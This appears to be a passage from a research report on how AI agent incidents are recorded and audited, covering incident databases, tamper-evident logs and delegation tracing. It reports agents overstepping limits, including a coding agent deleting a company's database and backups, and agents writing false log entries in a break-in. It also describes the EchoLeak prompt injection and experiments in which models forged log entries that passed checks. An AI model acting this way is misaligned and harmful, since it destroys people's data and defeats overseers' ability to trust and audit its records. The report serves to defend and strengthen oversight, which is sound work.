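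For each incident in the AI Incident Database, an editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. Other fields give the date, the alleged developer and deployer, the people or organisations harmed, and the products involved. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why so many incident titles contain the word "reportedly". Editors save the full text of each document, so it remains available if the publisher takes the page down. The database has no field for prompts or tool calls, although the saved text would include any log excerpts that a company had published.

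The OECD monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then discard irrelevant events and sort the rest into incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in fields such as the type of harm and its severity. The OECD does not independently check what the articles say.

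The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Investigations of agents usually take longer than that. The outside researchers published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it, so news of those findings could appear in a different entry from the first reports. Editors at the AI Incident Database instead add later documents to the original incident.

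### How many incidents involve agents

The AI Incident Database has a tag for agents. Editors apply it when a system has taken several consequential steps through tools or delegated authority, whether or not its maker calls it an agent. Its *AI agent systems* page lists at least 29 incidents. This count is a minimum, partly because editors don't have to tag older entries. It also includes cases where hackers used agents as tools or agents misbehaved during tests, so fewer of the listed incidents involve harm caused by ordinary deployed agents.

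The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 17,991 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026 by OECD's count. Some entries have a label for human involvement, such as "human-out-of-the-loop". But one entry with that label is about a warning that agents might get too much access to users' data, with no reported harm. A count based on the label would therefore mix warnings with actual failures.

### The Copilot logging defect in both databases

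The defect that let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise a file without leaving an audit entry appears in both databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* has one source, the account on Pistachio's website. The incident record's editor, Daniel Atherton, lists Microsoft as the alleged developer and deployer, and Copilot's business customers among those harmed. Software classified the cause as unintentional and the risk as a security vulnerability.

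The entry gives 4 July 2025 as the incident date, which is when Korman noticed the defect. The logs had been unreliable for at least a year before the fix on 17 August, but counting from the entry's date gives only 44 days.

The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* is based on six articles from 20 and 21 August, but they are not independent accounts, since two have the same headline and the story began with Korman. The monitor's software found no report of specific harm, but labelled the defect an incident because of the potential for harm. That reason contradicts the label, since under the OECD's definitions potential harm would make the defect a hazard.

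Calling this case an "incident" or an "issue" is defensible. Customers had reason to expect complete logs and did not get them, but nobody has shown that an intruder or dishonest employee took advantage of the missing logs. Under Atherton and McGregor's current guidance, a vulnerability that nobody had exploited would generally be an issue, not an incident.

| Question about the defect | Answer in the two entries | Record that could settle it |
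|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Copilot could read files without an audit entry | Already answered |
| Did Microsoft fix it and tell customers? | It fixed the defect but did not notify them | Already answered |
| When did it begin? | Not given | Microsoft's record of changes to Copilot |
| How often did entries go missing? | Not given | Copilot's internal record of files it retrieved, compared with the audit log |
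| Did anyone use it to hide something? | Not given | Prompts saved in users' mailboxes, compared with the audit log |
| Why did the software omit the entry? | Not given | Copilot's code and the logs of its components |

A security manager could still learn from either entry that the company's old audit logs might be incomplete. The manager would need records held by the company or Microsoft to find out whether anyone had exploited the defect.

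### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to help investigators work out why an agent failed. They borrowed the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to the conditions and management decisions behind it.

They divide causes into three groups. System factors are built into the agent, such as its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or a web page containing false information. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a poor decision or carries out a good one badly. The term "cognitive" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

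One incident can have causes from all three groups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how an agent in Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed a rental software company's data after "misinterpreting a routine task". The misinterpretation would be a cognitive error. The agent's access to the backups is a contextual factor, and the lack of a software safeguard to stop the deletion is a system factor. Removing the agent's access to the backups would protect them from any model's mistakes, but a company that looked only at the misinterpretation might switch to another model instead.

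### Applying the framework to EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, the hidden-email attack on Copilot. No one is known to have stolen data with it, but an investigator would need the same evidence if someone had.

| Possible cause | What the public knows | Evidence needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: Copilot's filters failed | They stopped neither the malicious email nor the disclosure, but their design is secret | Logs of each filter, documentation of the defences, and a record of changes before and after the fix |
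| Contextual: an attacker could put text in front of the model | The instructions arrived by email, but it is unclear what wording would work | The email, everything else Copilot retrieved, and details of what its tools could reach |
| Cognitive: the model mishandled the instructions | It either mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway | The model's reasoning, its responses and, ideally, new tests on the same version |

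The right fix depends on which of the two cognitive explanations is correct. If the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request, Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly. If the model recognised the attack and still complied, clearer marking would probably do little, and Microsoft would need to retrain the model or block the disclosure with separate software. The model's reasoning is the most direct evidence of which explanation is right, though it may not accurately reflect why the model complied. A company investigating a similar attack on Claude Cowork would not have access to that reasoning.

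Public incident databases include attempted prompt injections. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a petition to a Brazilian labour court with hidden text that was reportedly meant to manipulate an AI system named Galileu. Other courts can learn from such an entry to check petitions for hidden text, but they would need more evidence to know whether their own systems would have followed it.

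### What to publish and what to hold back

Much of this evidence is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should include in an incident report from what it should keep and give investigators on request.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component |
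| System documentation and access | Exact version of the model and agent, non-sensitive settings, links to public documentation | Training details, records of changes and, after severe incidents, access to the model itself |
| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it can do and what access it requires | The agent's calls, the data returned, any errors, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before and after |

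Companies could publish most of the information in the middle column without exposing their users. Even the exact model version, which neither Copilot entry gives, would help, because an investigator needs the same model to repeat a test.

Even a complete transcript may lack some of the tool evidence. Suppose an agent shops in a browser where the user accepted a data-sharing agreement a week earlier. The agent's session would not record that agreement, so the investigator would have to ask the user or whoever runs the browser. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask for such details when users report a problem.

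### Describing an incident as a sequence of steps

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a longer list of evidence for cases where an attacker has compromised an agent. They would describe the incident as a trajectory, the sequence of steps that led to it. For the wholesaler's leaked price list, for example, a report would start with the employee's request, then list each page the agent read, each note it saved to memory and each tool call, up to the sending of the email. The report would also identify who delegated the task and whose permissions the agent used at each step.

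The proposal distinguishes the autonomy an agent has by design from the autonomy it exercised during the incident. Autonomy can range from an agent whose code exposes private data only after a person approves it to one that runs code continuously with nobody checking. The wholesaler's agent might be designed to ask before sending any email, but an employee could have switched on automatic approval. A report that described only the design would wrongly suggest that a person had approved the leak.

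Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to document autonomy. A company could start by recording whether a person approved each consequential action or a setting allowed it. Cowork's telemetry already records this.

They make the same distinction for tools, listing those the agent could use separately from those it did use. They compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need. Investigators can also struggle to interpret what an agent did. If a log records only the screen position of a browser agent's click, they may not be able to tell that it pressed "approve".

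Detailed incident reports would create new risks. An attacker could cause an incident to force a company to reveal secrets in its report, or design an attack that the standard reporting form would not capture. Reports should identify the authentication tokens an agent used without reproducing them, because a reader could use a working token to get into the account.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to cover many incidents. This would work well for common failures, but a new kind of attack might fit none of the categories. Investigators would need free text most for such an attack.

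### Disagreement about what to report

Companies would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. In their July 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions differ on whether to include events that caused no harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only actual harm, while the AI Incident Database accepts near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt.

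The review also raises the question of how to count a recurring failure. If one faulty update makes an agent delete files at 500 companies, one database might record one incident and another might record 500. Both counts would be accurate, but the databases' totals would not be comparable.

Reporting frameworks also differ in the information they collect. The European Commission focuses on identifying the product, while the OECD asks more about how people were using the system and how autonomous it was. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks for more technical documentation. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. A short report may be enough to identify a case that needs investigation, but not to explain its cause.

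They propose starting with a short report and adding to it under the same reference number as more information emerges. The reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A report on the Copilot defect could then have marked the starting date "unknown" and separately recorded 4 July as the date Korman noticed the defect.

### What the numbers can show

Public databases are good for finding harms that recur in many places, and this doesn't require transcripts. The AI Incident Database (2026) reports that The Guardian picked up its analysis describing deepfake fraud as an established business model. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD incident monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes.

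The databases also give journalists figures for the growth of AI harm. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. Such figures are easy to misread. Let U be the number of times people use AI systems, h the share of uses that cause harm, and q the share of harmful events that end up in the database. The number of recorded incidents is

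N = Uhq.

If use doubles and the rate of harm falls by a quarter, N rises by 50% even if q stays the same. McGregor makes a similar point about driverless cars, which are becoming safer per mile while their use expands.

The share of events recorded also changes over time. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, at least 15 concerned Kosovo, more than the 11 it grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton explains that he had searched for older reports from Kosovo, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

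For agents in ordinary offices, q is probably very low. Several agent incidents in the AI Incident Database are deletions, including a case where Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos. People notice such losses quickly and have reason to complain in public. The wholesaler might not notice for weeks that its price list had leaked, and would then have little reason to announce it. The databases therefore probably overrepresent failures that are discovered quickly, but companies need old logs most for the failures they discover late.

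Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose accidents. McGregor points out that they need to catalogue accidents to improve their products, but that these records can expose them to liability. Security flaws are commercially easier to share, because companies already cooperate against attackers. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* found in 2024 that, with no mandatory reporting, the databases relied mainly on volunteers, irregular donations and reports from the public.

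### Confidential reporting

A confidential system, like the one European aviation already has, could collect what companies will not publish. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying details and gives people who report protection from punishment. It shows that reporting can be compulsory without discouraging people from speaking openly.

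Protecting staff who report incidents would also matter for AI, because monitoring software misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But while aviation staff are used to reporting safety problems, an office worker whose agent sends a file to the wrong person may not realise there is anything to report.

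In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated secure system for sharing detailed evidence about AI incidents. They warned that regulators might lack the expertise to analyse it, and that the public could not check conclusions based on secret records. They suggested publishing part of the evidence or regular summaries of trends. Summaries would help other companies avoid the same failure, but an outsider who doubted the explanation of one incident would still have to trust the people who had seen the logs.

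Confidentiality also cannot restore deleted records, such as the transcript of the wholesaler's Copilot Studio agent. The operators of a reporting system could reduce such losses by accepting a brief report as soon as a company suspects a problem and immediately telling the company which logs to preserve.

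## Proposals for records that the agent does not write

Companies that keep agent logs for years may be keeping files that the agents could have changed. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They found that most such agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. An attacker who could only send the agent messages was able to tamper with the log of every agent except Nanobot.

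The researchers used the recommended settings and gave each attack three attempts. They used a monitor in the operating system, rather than the agent's own account, to check whether an attack had worked. They recommend letting only the agent's core software write to the log and keeping the log in storage that prevents or reveals changes.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change produces a different one. The logging software calculates each entry's fingerprint F from the entry's text E and the fingerprint before it:

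Fₙ = hash(Fₙ₋₁, Eₙ)

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes three entries. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the price list | 0000 | 4b1e |
| 2 | Agent emails the price list to an outside address | 4b1e | 92c7 |
| 3 | Agent emails a summary to the purchasing manager | 92c7 | d03a |

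The software then sends the latest fingerprint, d03a, to a system that the agent cannot change.

If an intruder rewrites entry 2 to hide the outside address, its fingerprint changes to, say, 57f9. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 92c7, so the two no longer match. A more careful intruder would also recalculate entry 3, which makes the chain consistent again but changes its final fingerprint. An auditor can detect this by comparing the new final fingerprint with the stored d03a.

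But if the software never logged the outside email, entry 3 would follow directly from entry 1, the software would store the resulting fingerprint elsewhere, and every check would pass.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested such a log by editing and deleting entries at ten positions among 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed those at the final entry because no entry followed it. Storing fingerprints for batches of 100 events revealed these as well. Publishing the batch fingerprints also exposed an operator who kept two versions of the log for different readers. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that its system does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. The system also cannot ensure that anything written after an intruder has taken over the machine is trustworthy.

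*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that if a company runs the tamper-evident log itself, outsiders still have to trust the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service both parties trust may be cheaper. The wholesaler could email one fingerprint a day to its auditor.

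The time, storage and money these records require are not a serious obstacle. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. They estimated that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. *AuditWeave* (2026), on another such system, reports that chaining made logging 93 times slower but still allowed about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. An agent's model usually takes far longer to answer than either system takes to log an event.

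### Valid fingerprints on false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent software itself writes a false record. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs they made aider leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

The same researchers also found unintended omissions. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this problem or one similar to it, the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls, and nothing in those logs indicated a gap.

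Careful reading did not reliably identify altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to find the altered copies. One model found 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another found 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, found 37% and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

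### Turning a vague statement into one that records can settle

Suppose a firm tells its customers that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a statement until the firm specifies four things:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and period covered;
- the records needed and who writes each one;
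- the rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao adapts this from professional auditing, where an auditor checks before starting whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. The firm must settle all four before anyone reads the records, so that it can't redefine the claim after finding a failure.

In Zhao's worked case, the rewritten claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email. A separate authorisation server records the approval as a "grant", which contains the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

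The new claim is narrower than the original. It does not cover emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a price list into the body of such an email without violating the policy. But a customer can now see this limit and object to it.

The auditor needs the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. One proven violation contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant email and that each email complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must say which record is missing.

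| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| An email for which all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment | This email complied |
| An email to a press address that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no grant in a complete server log | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
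| An email with no grant in the agent's log, sent during an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed agent log with three emails and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email, because the sending account is shared |

The confirmation of the press email does not count as approval under P-7, because the agent's own interface recorded it. The user may still have intended to send the email. Zhao warns against reporting a violation where the server log was lost, since a grant may have existed. The auditor should report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure.

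### Three conditions and their proofs

Zhao sets three conditions for supporting such a claim and proves each with the same argument. Two possible versions of March could leave identical records, with the claim true in one and false in the other. A rule based only on those records must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong for one version and "contradicted" for the other, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

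The first condition is coverage, which means that if the agent sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log, some independent record must differ as a result. Otherwise, an auditor cannot distinguish that month from one in which every email complied. The agent's log alone can therefore never support the claim that every email complied.

The second is authorisation. If only the agent records approvals, its log could be the same whether a person approved every email in a month or all but one. The auditor therefore needs an independent record of each approval, including the email's recipient and attachment.

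The third is completeness, which is different from protection against changes. If the agent sent an email in March and never logged it, the fingerprints and signatures on the other entries would still pass every check, so they cannot show that the March log is complete.

Contradicting the claim takes much less. A confirmed email and a complete server log with no matching grant are enough.

The proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them, and that the independent records are accurate. The first assumption is optimistic, since some agents in the Hugging Face break-in made false entries. The three limits on support would hold without that assumption, because allowing invented entries only adds more possible histories. But the finding against the press email would be weaker. If staff share the account, the gateway's log shows only that someone sent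 the email, so the finding that it was the agent depends on the agent's own entry.

Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and did not test the method on a real agent. The paper suggests running such a test by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Checking the agent's log against another system

A mail server can provide the independent record because it logs deliveries whether or not the agent does. An investigator should check each log for emails missing from the other. If an email appears only in the server's log, the agent may have sent it without logging it, or someone else may have sent it. If an email appears only in the agent's log, the agent may have invented it, or the delivery may have failed. Wijk and colleagues used the same principle when they matched a sample of message-board posts with OpenAI's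 transcripts.

The comparison works only while both logs exist, and the mail log would not show an agent uploading the price list to a website instead. The logs are also not independent if the same administrator can edit both.

Dai and colleagues tested a broader check. They recorded the programs the agent software started, the files it changed and its exchanges with the model, and stored this record where the agent software could not alter it. They then compared the record with the agent's own log.

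In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules of comparison before running the agents. The check found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations. It flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, and one after they read the logs and added more exceptions.

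The researchers also asked an AI model that knew the rules to add false entries. None of its attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log did. A one-line correction stopped this in the next round, although it caused two false alarms among 21 unaltered logs from one agent.

Recording at both points matters because the agent software might give false information to the model as well as to the log. In 11 runs, the researchers made the software report a failed test as passed to both. The record of model traffic contained the same false result, but the record of programs run revealed the failure every time because it included the test's failure code.

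The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and involved only coding agents. The results are strong evidence that the comparison can work, but not that it would work as well for an office agent that runs all day.

### What to record when one agent gives work to another

A log becomes harder to interpret when an agent delegates part of its task, as when the wholesaler's purchasing agent asks a haulage company's agent to book a delivery. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the following kinds of information.

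| What to log | In this example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Book 40 pallets for under €2,000 | Whether the haulier's agent did what it was asked |
| Authority | The employee who started the task, the permissions passed on and when they expire | Whether either agent exceeded its permissions |
| Inputs | The order and delivery address | What information left the wholesaler |
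| Outputs | The booking and its price | What the purchasing agent relied on next |
| Approvals | The manager who accepted the price, and when | Whether the approval covered this booking |

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would also identify which agent planned an action and which carried it out. A summary such as "the agent decided" loses that distinction.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs may not reveal which task an action belonged to. Suppose an employee asks one agent to compare prices and prepare salary letters at the same time. The log shows that the agent read the price list, read the salary table and posted a message in a chat, but it would be identical whichever task the message belonged to. They propose giving each task an ID, attaching it to every action and recording the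 parent task whenever an agent delegates. A gateway outside the agent has to issue the IDs, because a compromised agent could otherwise label its actions with the wrong one.

A simulation of the problem used thousands of overlapping tasks. In one workflow, a conventional method of grouping log entries recovered a median of only 6% of a task's actions. Two other methods recovered all of them at the median, but scored 169 and 1,543 on a measure of ambiguity where 1 means a single possible answer. In another workflow, the first method worked perfectly at the median. The new IDs scored 1 for every action that passed through the gateway, but the design guarantees this score, so the simulation is better at measuring the weakness of ordinary logs than at testing the IDs.

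### Who is responsible, and how to join the records

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which includes the guidance by Bengio and colleagues, divides responsibility for these records. Developers should build in logging of inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and let users inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect it from tampering and monitor it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent, even across organisations.

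That rule makes sense when one company coordinates all the agents. But the wholesaler and the haulier may each coordinate its own agents, so neither is clearly responsible for the joint record. The Consensus is also only guidance, so it cannot oblige either company to cooperate.

Proposals differ on whether to record reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and contracts may forbid logging it. Model companies often withhold the full reasoning anyway, so a record of what the agent read and did is a more dependable minimum.

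Surapani and colleagues describe matching records across organisations as an unsolved problem. Each company may use different task IDs, clocks and formats, and may delete its records at a different time. Many companies have trouble even within their own systems. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

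The companies also need to prove that the request was genuine. If only the haulier's agent signs the record, someone who steals its signing key could invent a request from the wholesaler. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) shows that a second signature from the delegating agent, covering the whole record, prevents this.

Common standards are at an early stage. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the technical standards behind email and the web. Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted it as individuals, so it has no formal standing. A related proposal for an IETF working group, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, would have defined common audit records and a way to pass audit information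 between systems. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on it in July 2026.

### Privacy and practical limits

A complete second record duplicates everything sensitive in the first. The outside record that Dai and colleagues used had to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, and was 2.78 times their size as actually stored. Zhao would keep only what is needed to reach the verdict. To check the March claim, the mail gateway needs to record the sender, recipient, time and attachment fingerprint, but not the text of the email.

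Pirch and colleagues also recommend selective logging and restricted access. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. This selective disclosure relies on the company's cooperation. If a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in that batch becomes readable.

Tamper-evident logs can still allow deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' permissions, erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified. The company can prove that the agent made a certain decision on a certain day, but can no longer show what the agent had read. A fingerprint can also reveal content that is easy to guess, such as an email address, unless the software mixes in a secret value when computing it.

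An outside record is complete only if the agent cannot bypass it. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one they were recording. A company that runs its own agent can do the same. A Copilot Studio customer cannot insert a recorder between Microsoft's software and the model. If the customer also uses Exchange Online, Microsoft writes both the agent's transcript and the mail log. Comparing the two records could still reveal a fault in one system, but the customer would be relying on Microsoft for both.

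Software companies can also refuse to release code that lacks a proper record of the agent's work. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose linking each code change to signed logs of the agent sessions that produced it, and blocking the change if the logs are missing. Both work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases. They do not report having run the complete system, and they acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that the record is complete or true. But a missing record would stop the release, so the company would discover the gap before the code was in use.
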